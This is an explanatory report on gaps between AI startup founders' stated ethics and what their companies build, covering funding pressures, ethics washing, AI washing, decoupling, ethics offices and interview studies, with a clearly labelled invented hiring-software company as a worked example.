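# AI Startup Founders' Stated Ethics and What Their Companies Build

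## What startups promise about AI and how it can be checked

Many founders of artificial intelligence (AI) startups say they follow ethical principles, such as making software that treats people fairly, keeps personal data private or shows users how it reached an answer. In one survey, 58% of AI startups reported having such principles. People in the industry call putting them into practice responsible AI. This work includes bias tests, documentation and limits on use, and it takes staff and time that young companies rarely have to spare. Researchers who study these companies often find products and priorities that do not match the principles. Sometimes they find a founder who was more careful inside the company than the marketing suggested.

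People can easily allege a mismatch between founders' stated ethics and what their companies build, but it is hard to prove. Founders make most of the relevant decisions in private, small companies leave few records, and a startup may have changed its product or closed before anyone looks.

### How an early-stage startup lives

A startup typically spends more than it earns for years, and its founders cover the difference by selling shares in rounds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) describes the seed round as typically a company's first, with money from friends and family, early-stage funds or wealthy individuals called angel investors. A Series A round often supports a company that has some customers and a proof of its idea, and a Series B round pays for expansion. Much of the money in these later rounds is venture capital, which funds invest in many young companies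 in the hope that a few will produce very large gains. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI entrepreneurs, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) counted a company as early-stage if it had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond Series B.

Most of these companies are far below $50 million. Among startups that use Carta's software to record who owns their shares, the median software company raised $4.1 million at seed, $14.4 million at Series A and $25 million at Series B in the six months to July 2026, according to Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*.

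That cash has to last until the next round. A startup's runway, the number of months before its money runs out, is its cash divided by its burn rate, the amount it uses up each month. The usual advice is to raise a new round every 18 to 24 months. *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* (Walker, 2026) reported that the median gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years at the end of 2025. A startup that had to make the median seed round last that long could burn about $180,000 a month. A two-month delay for a fairness study would use up nearly a tenth of the round.

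Many startups that raise seed money do not raise a next round. *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that 32.6% of startups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019 had reached Series A two years later, and that the share has stayed below 30% for every group since the third quarter of 2021. *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* (Walker, 2025) puts the share at 24% by November 2025 for companies that raised seed money in 2022. Some of the rest may have decided to live on revenue, though Walker doubts that this accounts for much. Startups therefore put finding paying customers ahead of nearly everything else, because customers bring in cash and help persuade the next investor.

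Several parties can make demands of a startup. Funds carry out due diligence before they invest, reading legal and financial documents and questioning the management. Customers can refuse to sign, and a hospital or employer that supplies data can set conditions on its use. Regulators have a lot of influence in some industries, such as medical devices, but very little in others until somebody complains. Staff can object or leave, but startups often pay them partly in stock options (the right to buy shares later at a fixed price), which are worth having only if the company's value rises. The people the software judges, such as job applicants or patients, usually have no contract with the startup and little say.

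A startup may have no one whose job is responsible AI. *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023) quotes Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the industry group Responsible Innovation Labs, as saying that large firms have responsible-AI teams and people with doctorates in the subject, while early-stage companies do not.

### Where founders state their ethics

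A startup's most visible statement about AI ethics is the principles page on its website. The page costs almost nothing to publish, is written for everyone, and tends to be general. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites scholars who warn that companies can use an ethics statement in place of real accountability.

In investor pitches, founders present the same values as reasons to buy shares, arguing that a fair product will sell better or carry less legal risk. Before buying, large customers may send a questionnaire with narrower questions, such as whether the startup tests its model for bias or where it stores data. A false answer can have consequences because the customer may write the answers into the contract. Founders also talk about ethics in interviews, on the record with journalists and usually anonymously with researchers. Anonymity can make them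 more candid.

Finally, a company may set internal rules, such as not releasing a model to customers until it has passed a certain test. These rules affect the product most directly, and outsiders are the least likely to see them. Principles pages are easy for researchers to collect, but they bind founders the least.

### Three gaps

There are at least three gaps between what AI companies say and what they do, though critics often speak of them as one. A company can have any of these gaps without the others.

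A startup's product decisions can conflict with its founder's stated values. For example, a founder might say that privacy matters and then train a model on customers' messages without asking them. To find out whether a value influences decisions, one has to look at cases where following it meant losing money, data, staff or time, such as by turning a customer away. A founder who has never faced such a choice may be sincere, but that sincerity hasn't been tested.

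A startup's internal practice can also be better or worse than its public message suggests. Winecoff and Watkins met founders who used inflated language about AI with investors and clients but held their own models to strict scientific standards. Anyone judging these companies by their marketing would have thought them more careless than they were.

The remaining gap is between what a company claims its product can do and what it can actually do. Such claims need not involve ethics. Nisli (2026) describes the case of Nate, a shopping app whose founder, according to the SEC's complaint, told investors that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases without human help. The complaint alleges that contract workers handled the vast majority of them. A product can also work as advertised and still violate the company's stated principles.

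Writers on the subject use three terms for these gaps, often without distinguishing them clearly. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would require real concessions. Critics first made the charge against large technology companies in the late 2010s. It is hard to prove because Green's definition includes a motive. That motive also fits startups imperfectly, because an eight-person company unknown to regulators has little regulation to avoid. If its founders profess ethics they don't act on, they are more likely doing it for customers and investors. For startups, it makes sense to use the term a little more broadly, for talk or symbols of ethics that make a company look responsible without changing what it builds or sells.

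AI washing, which falls under the capability gap, means overstating what a company's AI does or falsely claiming that the company uses AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) likens it to greenwashing, the exaggeration of environmental credentials, because outsiders have trouble checking either kind of claim. Companies can also mislead people by concealing AI that they do use. *AI-washing* (2025), a paper on how consumers judge these practices, calls the overstatement "deceptive boasting" and the concealment "deceptive denial", and notes that people have so far used the term AI washing only for the boasting.

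Decoupling, an older idea from the sociology of organisations, is a lasting separation between an organisation's formal statements and its daily work. A team that waives its bias-testing rule at every release has decoupled, whereas a team that skips one test before a deadline has only broken the rule. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, add a less obvious kind, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does little to achieve its aim. For example, a startup might run every bias test it promised and still produce unfair results because the tests measure the wrong thing.

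### Lying, failing and not knowing

None of this shows whether a founder is dishonest. A founder deceives only if they know the statement is false. A founder may instead mean a promise but lack the data, money or skill to keep it. Other promises are untested, because nobody has checked the product or because keeping the promise has not yet required the company to give anything up.

*Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Its findings suggest that managers deliberately separate policy from practice, according to how they see their interests, when they know far more than outsiders about what the company does. The separation can also happen unintentionally when outsiders want conflicting things. Startups are much smaller, but they tend to face both conditions at once, with investors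 who cannot judge the technology and customers who want something other than what the investors want. An observer therefore cannot tell from the theory alone whether a founder is breaking a promise deliberately.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. A founder who advertises unbiased software without testing it can therefore face a complaint even if he believes the claim. The FTC brought one against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software (and not an early-stage startup), alleging that it lacked evidence for its claim of zero gender or racial bias. "Zero bias" is both an ethical promise and a statement about capability, which is one reason people confuse ethics washing with AI washing.

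### What the evidence can show

Interviews are good for finding out how founders understand their own choices. By asking 23 people at 20 American startups to explain themselves, Winecoff and Watkins learned that some founders disliked the hype and used it anyway. But they recruited participants through mailing lists, direct messages and personal contacts, and founders who agree to talk to academics may be more reflective than most. One founder described refusing clients' requests because of values, but the study interviewed no clients who could confirm this. Interviews at 20 companies can also show that a pattern exists without showing how common it is.

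With a few hundred survey responses, researchers can count how many startups have ethical principles and see whether those startups turn customers away more often than others do. But the same person usually reports both the principles and the conduct, and knows which answers sound better. A respondent who ticks "we test for bias" may mean a monthly audit or a single afternoon spent checking a spreadsheet. Companies that have closed do not reply, so a survey would miss any startup that failed partly because of ethical caution.

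Documents do not depend on anyone's memory, and many carry a date, but they are usually meant to persuade. Researchers who measure AI washing therefore compare a company's language with evidence of actual work, such as patents, research spending or the share of employees with AI job titles. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China, points out that a company can keep its text modest and exaggerate in promotional graphics. Early-stage startups pose a more basic problem, because a company of eight people may have no patents and one employee with "AI" in his title, and neither fact is much evidence of how good its software is.

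Enforcement records give the most detailed account of particular facts, because investigators can compel people to hand over documents and testify. However, a complaint is only one side's allegation, and a settlement may leave the facts undecided. The larger problem is that some cases never come to light. Most startups raise money under a set of exemptions called Regulation D, and the SEC does not routinely review their pitch materials beforehand. As Nisli notes, a fraud may go undetected for some time if no investor or whistleblower comes forward. Nate's claims were discredited after a news report. The absence of an enforcement case is therefore almost no evidence that a startup has kept its promises. Regulators can also check a number, such as a 93% automation rate, more easily than a founder's assurance that the team cares about fairness, so enforcement records are more useful for finding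 false claims about capability than failures to live up to stated values.

### An invented example: Sorrel

Sorrel is an invented company, with invented staff, customers and figures. It has eight employees and makes software that ranks job applicants.

Sorrel's two founders raise $4 million in seed money. They write "Every applicant gets a fair chance" on their principles page and promise "bias-free ranking" in their pitch. They have not tested the software, because they have no customers and so no applicants to test it on. They do write an internal rule against releasing the software if it shortlists any group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb that US employment regulators adopted in 1978. When a large retailer sends a questionnaire asking whether Sorrel tests for bias, the founders answer yes, although they only plan to.

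Seventeen months later, Sorrel is spending $180,000 a month and has $940,000 left, enough for about five months. The retailer offers $600,000 a year if the software goes live within three weeks. The founders run their test on the retailer's old applications, from 200 men and 200 women. The software shortlists 80 of the men (40%) and 60 of the women (30%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test.

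The engineer who built the model objects that 400 applicants is a small sample. His objection has only a little merit, because if the software treated men and women alike, chance would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. The test is useless for age because only 14 of the applicants were over 55. Collecting better data and retraining the model would take eight weeks.

The founders could ask the retailer to wait, but they might lose its business. They could also turn the ranking off and sell a plain tool for sorting applications at half the price. Instead, they launch on time with the ranking on and agree among themselves to watch the results.

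That decision makes their product inconsistent with their stated value. The principles page now also contradicts what the founders know internally, and "bias-free" is false by their own measure. They may not have set out to deceive investors, since they hadn't tested the claim when they wrote it in the pitch, but repeating it to Series A investors now would be a lie. On age, they are unable to meet their standard, at least until they have more applicants. Whether Sorrel has decoupled its rule from its work depends on what happens at the next release.

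Suppose Sorrel's founders had sold the plain tool instead and given up $300,000 a year. Outsiders would have had almost no way to see it. The principles page would read the same, and the company would still answer yes to survey questions about whether it had principles and tested for bias. An interviewer might hear about the choice, but founders who gave up $300,000 have more reason to talk about their decision than founders who launched. A regulator would probably learn of neither decision unless a rejected applicant or an unhappy employee complained.

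## Company AI principles and the charge of ethics washing, from 2016

Startups' principles pages follow a model that large companies, governments and non-profits developed quickly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 documents containing ethical guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19, one more than government agencies did. The list includes Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Sony and OpenAI, which was then a young research laboratory.

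In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) trace companies' interest in ethics to a series of scandals, including the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election, racial bias in facial recognition, and software built for the battlefield. Nearly all the ethics staff they interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed.

Most of the 84 documents use the same words. Transparency appears in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. But Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differ on what the words mean, why they matter and how to act on them. To make AI more transparent, companies mostly propose technical fixes, while data protection offices and non-profits are the main advocates of audits. Few documents define responsibility. Some principles also conflict. A developer may need more personal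 data to make a model less biased, but people who value their privacy may not want to provide it. The invented company Sorrel would face that conflict if it tried to gather more records of older applicants.

In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster cites an earlier study that found a similar pattern in the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, as listed in 1994. Low-cost measures such as ethics codes were common, but the companies varied widely in how far they put the codes into practice.

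Almost all the companies in the 2019 count were large and well established. One document did come from an organisation close to startups, the ethics committee of Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme that gave young AI companies access to computing power. Otherwise startups borrowed the format from larger companies. Some people in the industry told Metcalf and colleagues that newer companies weren't yet profitable enough to be expected to develop their own ethics practices, but could adopt tools that richer companies had paid for. A founder can easily copy the five common headings from a large company's website, but would still need staff to work out what they require.

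### Google's nine-day council

Google published its AI principles in June 2018. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders to help it apply the principles to hard cases such as facial recognition. The members would be unpaid and meet four times a year, and Google's developers could ignore their advice.

Google employees particularly objected to one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. A group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate demanded that Google remove her. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

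The council became a standard example of ethics washing, but it is an imperfect one because it never advised on anything, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened. Employees also protested over who sat on it, so they probably thought the seats mattered. The council's design is better evidence for the charge. Google could have taken credit for the council while ignoring everything it recommended, and outsiders might never have found out. A startup that lists a professor as its ethics adviser has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale if the founders can overrule her in private.

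### Ethics in place of law

Critics were by then calling this "ethics-washing", a term that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argues that governments that could not or would not regulate technology were presenting ethics as a policy, and that companies welcomed it as a softer alternative to law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. The story is one critic's recollection of one panel, but it illustrates how a company can discuss its values at length while avoiding the question of whether it broke the law.

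Wagner applies the same argument to the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the rights, which are already law, should not be enforced instead of turned into guidelines, which makes them look optional.

He does not reject ethics altogether. He proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

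- early and regular engagement with everyone who has a stake in the technology
- independent oversight from outside
- openness about how and why decisions were made
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict

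An eight-person company would struggle to pay for independent oversight, but meeting the last criterion would cost it almost nothing. Sorrel's founders could have written on their principles page that employment law already forbids discrimination in hiring, and that their own 80% rule comes on top of it. Applicants would then have known how much of "a fair chance" was a legal right and how much was the company's promise.

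The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of 52 members of the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines, made a similar argument. The guidelines came out in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 members came from companies, or 26 counting lobbying associations, and that only four were experts in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. In slides for the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines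 "strongly industry-dominated".

Metzinger defines ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation. He told university leaders that companies were doing this, Times Higher Education reported. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some passages that the group left out of the guidelines, shared his disappointment and endorsed the charge of "ethical white-washing" in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019). Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, also told Klöver and Fanta that industry was too dominant.

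A section on long-term risks, such as AI that develops a consciousness of its own, also disappeared. In this case the pressure came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, Metzinger called the result a compromise he was "not proud" of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

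The debate did not prevent regulation either. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some forms of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, which covers part of Metzinger's list. The debate may have delayed regulation, because the expert group was also supposed to advise on laws and, according to Klöver and Fanta, suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time.

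Neither argument carries over easily to startups, which have little regulation to put off.

### Ethics as a job in Silicon Valley

Metcalf and colleagues looked for the problem inside companies by interviewing 17 people at established technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and drawing on their own fieldwork in the industry. Most of the interviewees had some formal responsibility for ethics. The researchers call these people "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying that someone "owns" a project.

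The paper argues that they were sincere but carried out ethics work according to the same beliefs that had caused the trouble. One was that the industry hires the most able people, who can therefore be trusted to judge moral questions too. Another was that a hard social problem has a technical solution, such as a checklist or software that measures bias. The last was that the market limits how much ethics work a company can do, so the work must not cost much. A company with these beliefs will tend to buy or build a tool, run it and treat the problem as solved.

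Metcalf and colleagues expected two bad results. First, companies may come to treat ethical failures as ordinary risks. They compare this to Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers followed reasonable procedures and gradually got used to warning signs. NASA at least had a list of losses it would not tolerate, which technology companies lack. Second, companies copy each other based on partial information. They study their rivals' public scandals but rarely hear about a product that another company quietly decided not to launch, so the whole industry can end up with the same blind spots. Startups that copy the large companies' principles would inherit these blind spots.

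The paper also claims that young companies may begin discussing ethics only once they are confident of surviving. Its evidence is that the companies investing in formal ethics governance were mature and successful. This is good evidence of when companies create ethics jobs, but weaker evidence of when founders start making ethical decisions. A founder can turn down a customer on ethical grounds without creating a job or a committee, and interviews at companies with more than 1,000 employees would seldom reveal such decisions.

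### Replies to the critics

As the criticism spread, some people began to treat ethics itself as a trick. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing was increasing but thinks this reaction, which she calls "ethics bashing", is also a mistake. People who engage in it reduce ethics to the boards and codes that companies set up, then dismiss moral philosophy as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political action, or ivory-tower talk. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into what people should do, and it can examine whether companies should regulate themselves at all. The critics also make a moral argument when they say that a company should not profit from a promise it ignores.

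Bietti's reply is a better defense of moral philosophy than of companies, because the value of studying ethics doesn't make a principles page more credible. Green instead sees the dispute as being about what "ethics" includes and who gets to define it. A startup that defines fairness as passing its own test keeps its word when it passes, even if the applicants it rejected might have chosen a different test.

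*Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020), which drew on interviews with people in industry, activists and scholars, found considerable variation in how firms used ethics. The dismissive view persists, however. Biopolitical Philosophy's August 2026 blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* argues that companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profit. That may describe many companies, but it is too simple as an account of all of them.

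In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt criticizes ethics washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. He also objects to "us-washing", his term for blaming AI in order to flatter ourselves. His example is a note he once saw taped to a railway station's cash register, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who had already turned smiles into a work instruction should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that commiserate on cue. He refuses to treat consumers as innocent victims of greedy producers.

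This is a fair point about Sorrel's customer, the retailer, which wanted the software fast and checked for bias with a questionnaire. But sharing the blame widely can make it hard to hold anyone to account, and Sorrel's founders had test results that the retailer did not.

### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

Scholars of technology policy have proposed a way for outsiders to judge a common kind of company, one that advertises an ethics office. They call the office symbolic if it presents itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't change what the company does. Unlike Green's definition of ethics washing, this test doesn't require guessing at motives, because an office can be symbolic even if the people in it are thoughtful and well-meaning.

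The test asks whether the office has power, and it borrows its idea of power from a 1971 theory of how departments influence one another. An office has power if it meets three conditions:

- It helps the company cope with uncertainty, for example about how users or regulators will react to a product.
- The company could not easily replace it, because its members know things that nobody else there knows.
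- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that the company's main work would quickly suffer if it closed.

Google's council would have failed on the last condition. It sat outside the company and met once a quarter, and product teams could have carried on without it. The condition also helps in reading later events. Microsoft disbanded a team called Ethics and Society in March 2023 and went on releasing AI products at speed, which suggests that the team had not been central. (Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.)

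An outsider cannot observe power directly, so the test includes questions to ask the company. Does the office set specific requirements for product teams? Can it refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? Do the teams comply? What is its budget, who can fire its members, and may former employees criticise the company in public? The scholars argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer reasonable questions about them, so a refusal is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof. If a company never advertised any ethics, its silence is not evidence either way.

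A company that passes the test may still be ethics washing. A powerful office may have too few people to cover a large organisation. It may enforce its rules except when a deadline is close, or executives may use it to hide misconduct. The test also relies heavily on what companies say about themselves, and one with a good communications department could give detailed answers that are hard to check. The most useful question is probably whether the office has ever stopped a product, because the answer should include the product's name, the date and someone who opposed the decision.

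The test doesn't work well in a firm of ten people. Such a firm has no departments for an ethics office to influence, and the person in charge of ethics is usually a founder. Founders cope with uncertainty, are hard to replace and are central to everything the firm does, so almost any founder in charge of ethics would pass, even one who never thinks about ethics. The rule about silence also works badly, because a founder with five months of cash left may ignore a researcher's email for reasons unrelated to ethics.

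Part of the test still applies if one asks about decisions instead of offices: who besides the founders can stop a release, whether anyone has done so, and what consequences they faced. At Sorrel, the founders both wrote and waived the 80% rule. Nobody else had a say, though someone could have. The scholars expect ethics offices to gain power when customers, governments or important people such as major investors and hard-to-replace workers demand it. A small firm has several such people. The one engineer who understands the model can probably delay a launch more easily than an ethics specialist at a company of 100,000, if she is willing to risk her job and her stock options.

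### What companies say outside and do inside

Researchers can ask ethics staff at large companies whether they have this kind of power. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, at firms with about 6,000 employees or more. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

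The interviewees mostly described their colleagues as friendly and willing, but the way their companies worked made ethics work difficult. Product managers controlled time and money and had launch dates to meet, and they often consulted the ethics team after the model was finished. Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, and the benefits of an ethics review rarely show up in either. When one interviewee recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff depended on.

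These workers had little formal authority, so they had to persuade people one at a time, and those who pushed hard felt they were risking their careers. A worker the paper calls Kate said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Technology companies advertise ethics to the public, but Kate, who was paid to work on it inside one, had learned to avoid the word. A search of such a company's internal messages for "ethics" would therefore miss some of the work.

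A small minority of interviewees described mandatory impact assessments at the start of a project, with a committee reviewing sensitive uses, and usually viewed them favourably. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but they fit the interviews. The study's main weakness is that it relies mostly on ethics workers' accounts. Ali and colleagues also did not follow particular products to see which recommendations the teams adopted.

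Some of this would not happen at a startup. An eight-person company has no distant ethics team for a product manager to overlook, and an engineer can raise a worry with the founder over lunch. The pressure from launch dates and growth figures probably does exist at startups, and may be worse where a missed launch threatens the next funding round. The personal risk also differs, because an engineer at a small company is harder to ignore but has nobody else to appeal to if the founder says no.

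In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (October 2025), Aaronson and Moreno compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek say in different places. They read the companies' websites, searched technical reports for words such as "fair", "privacy" and "accountable", and then asked each company's chatbot five questions about its training, such as how its developers had trained it to promote fairness.

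Google wrote the most about responsible AI on its websites, while OpenAI concentrated on safety and DeepSeek's American site did not mention responsible AI. None of the four companies named anyone accountable for it. The chosen words made up 391 of the roughly 98,000 words in the technical reports, or about 0.4%. Nearly half of the 391 were forms of "safety", and "human rights" did not appear. The chatbots gave agreeable answers with few specifics. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the companies had not made responsible AI a priority.

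The conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Word counts are a crude measure of priorities, and this count included "responsiveness" under "responsible" and "account" under "accountability". The search covered only three companies because xAI had published no technical report at the time. For OpenAI, it used the report on GPT-4, although the chatbot tested ran on the later GPT-4o. The chatbots' answers about their training are the least reliable evidence. A chatbot produces likely text and normally has no record of how its developers built it, so a fluent answer about fairness training is little evidence that the training took place. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this objection but think the answers still reflect the developers' priorities.

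Aaronson and Moreno mostly compare statements with other statements. They come closest to examining conduct when they discuss privacy. All four chatbots said their developers had trained them to protect it, but the study cites reports that users' conversations with OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots had appeared in search engine results.

The method would work even less well on startups. Most have a website, but few publish a searchable technical report. Many also build their products on a larger company's model, so a question about how that model was trained to be fair would concern the supplier's work. To learn about the startup's own choices, a researcher would have to ask its staff what they had tested and what they did when a test went badly.

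## Interviews with small AI teams, 2019 to 2022

Researchers began interviewing small AI teams about ethics in 2019. They had little earlier research to draw on, and as late as 2022 Winecoff and Watkins counted only a handful of studies of ethical AI development at smaller firms. Most of the early evidence comes from four studies from these years. They predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and many of the teams they cover were still training their own models.

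### "Just a prototype"

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, studied three healthcare projects in Finland to learn how developers treat ethics when it isn't a formal requirement. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a speech-recognition tool to help with diagnosis, and the third an indoor navigation tool. The researchers interviewed eight people face to face: four developers, a data analyst, a consultant and two people who ran projects. They described the projects as startup-like because the teams had little money or time and were building prototypes that real customers tried out, but the companies may not have been startups.

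The researchers chose healthcare because they expected developers there to think about ethics more than most. Medicine has a long ethical tradition, and Finland regulates patient data strictly. If these teams ignored ethics, teams making shopping apps probably did too.

The interviews covered three ideas. Transparency meant that people could inspect the system and find out who had made which decisions about it. Accountability meant that someone could explain and justify those decisions to the people affected. Responsibility was more personal, and a developer could test it by asking, "would I be fine with using my own system?" The researchers then separated the developers' concerns from their actions, since a concern that never changes anyone's work shows little commitment.

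None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect people. The diagnostic tool could influence whether a doctor diagnosed a memory illness, and people could take the test unsupervised. Its developers thought users would not be curious about how it worked. They thought it was enough to make clear that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis.

The developers counted only physical injury as harm. The data analyst on the marginalisation project said the tool might affect how a region distributed its funds or lead a school to do something useless, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". No team had planned for misuse or for a model that behaved unexpectedly after release.

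Several interviewees said they left these questions aside because they were only building a prototype. One called the system an experiment to show that such a thing was possible, and saw no issue of responsibility in it.

Customers were testing the teams' prototypes, and one developer said the team put its system in front of end users with a note that it was still in development. Calling a system a prototype is a reasonable excuse for skipping a full ethical review if nobody uses it and the team will throw it away, because a team that reviewed every discarded idea would get little finished. But prototypes tend to become products, and choices about data and training made during an experiment may be hard to undo once customers depend on them.

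In *What Is the Cost of AI Ethics?*, Kemell and Vakkuri (2024) compare ethics to software quality, which companies also used to neglect and which is cheaper to build in early than to repair later. They mention a chatbot that went out of service after giving diet advice to people who had sought help for eating disorders. The comparison is plausible, but they have no figures for the cost of ethical repairs and concede that the cost of AI ethics is still unclear.

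The excuse that software is only a prototype is especially weak for an early-stage startup, which may spend most of its life on prototypes. Sorrel's founders could fairly have used it in their first months, when they had no applicants to test their software on. Seventeen months later, the same software was about to rank a retailer's applicants, and nobody could have pointed to an obvious day when it stopped being a prototype.

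Founders outside AI postpone ethics too. In *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*, Ustek-Spilda describes a developer in London who had just started a company making wearable connected devices. When Ustek-Spilda asked whether she faced ethical challenges, the developer said that ethics never made it onto her to-do list, and that she might have time for it one day but not while she was starting a company. Ustek-Spilda often heard versions of this answer.

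The Finnish developers also did several things that an ethicist would have praised, though they didn't think of them as ethics. They documented their code, kept notes of meetings and used version control, software that records who changed what and when. An outsider could therefore have worked out who had made which decision, which is half of what the researchers meant by transparency. The developers took pride in handling errors and had established ways of doing it, although only the diagnostic team described monitoring errors once people were using the system. They also knew they had to protect the sensitive data they held, but one developer admitted that his team hadn't paid much attention to this yet.

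The other half of transparency is understanding how the system reaches its results, and this varied by project. The marginalisation team understood its algorithms in depth and could show which factors had produced a result. It had the mathematical skill, and transparency was a formal requirement of the project. The other two teams built on outside components that they did not fully understand. Developers on the diagnostic project agreed that transparency could matter, but nobody had required it, so their managers set aside no resources for it.

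Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers lack methods and tools for acting on their concerns. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study of five companies by the same group, found that developers considered ethics important in principle, but that none of the companies used any tool or method for it.

The evidence fits just as well with the explanation that the developers were not waiting for a tool because they had not thought about harm. Those on the healthcare projects seem to have considered possible harms only when an interviewer asked about them. The sample was also very small, and all four developers and the data analyst were junior staff who may not have known what their managers had discussed. Because the researchers' framework left out fairness, the study provides little evidence about whether the teams checked for bias.

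### Testing on a small budget

Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, asked about bias in interviews with 17 people who used machine learning or directed its use, 12 of them at startups. The others worked for two publicly listed companies, a small real-estate company, a city government and a venture capital firm. The smallest companies had fewer than 15 employees, and the largest had about 100 engineers. The paper does not give the interviewees' countries. Hopkins and Booth held the interviews by video, usually for about an hour. To make people comfortable, they took notes instead of recording, so the accuracy of their quotations depends on those notes.

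Several other companies refused to take part because they "don't do ML", even though their marketing featured machine learning. Some of them may have been modest about their work rather than admitting to AI washing. Some of the organisations that did take part also said they didn't do ML, yet every interviewee used at least linear regression, a basic statistical method that often counts as machine learning.

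Hopkins and Booth report that nearly every organisation worried about accidentally releasing a biased model, and list 11 interviewees who said so. The chief executive of a machine-learning consultancy called bias the biggest business concern for companies adopting the technology. Yet none of the 17 had an effective way to evaluate fairness, and three said they wanted one.

A startup that analysed videos of dogs shows how a lack of money can make bias worse without anyone intending it. Training a model involves chance, so several models trained on the same data will have different faults. A rich company can train many and keep the best, but this startup could afford to train only one. Whenever the team retrained its model with new videos, the model might unpredictably get worse at something it had done well. The team therefore avoided adding new kinds of data until users' needs required it.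 This made the product more consistent, but breeds that were scarce in the old videos stayed scarce in the training data. A company whose software judged people could make the same decision for the same reasons.

Investors can add to this pressure. Hopkins and Booth note that teams often use accuracy figures to satisfy investors. A team that needs a good figure for its next pitch has a reason not to diversify its data, since doing so could lower accuracy.

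Another startup recommended products to shoppers. Its staff had considered promoting a wider range of brands, but many brands supplied messy data that harmed the model's performance. Cleaning the data would have cost too much for a company just entering the market, so the startup kept to a few familiar brands, though nobody there set out to disadvantage small ones. Hopkins and Booth point out that even a system that recommends shirts can deepen inequality, for instance by consistently ranking minority-owned brands low.

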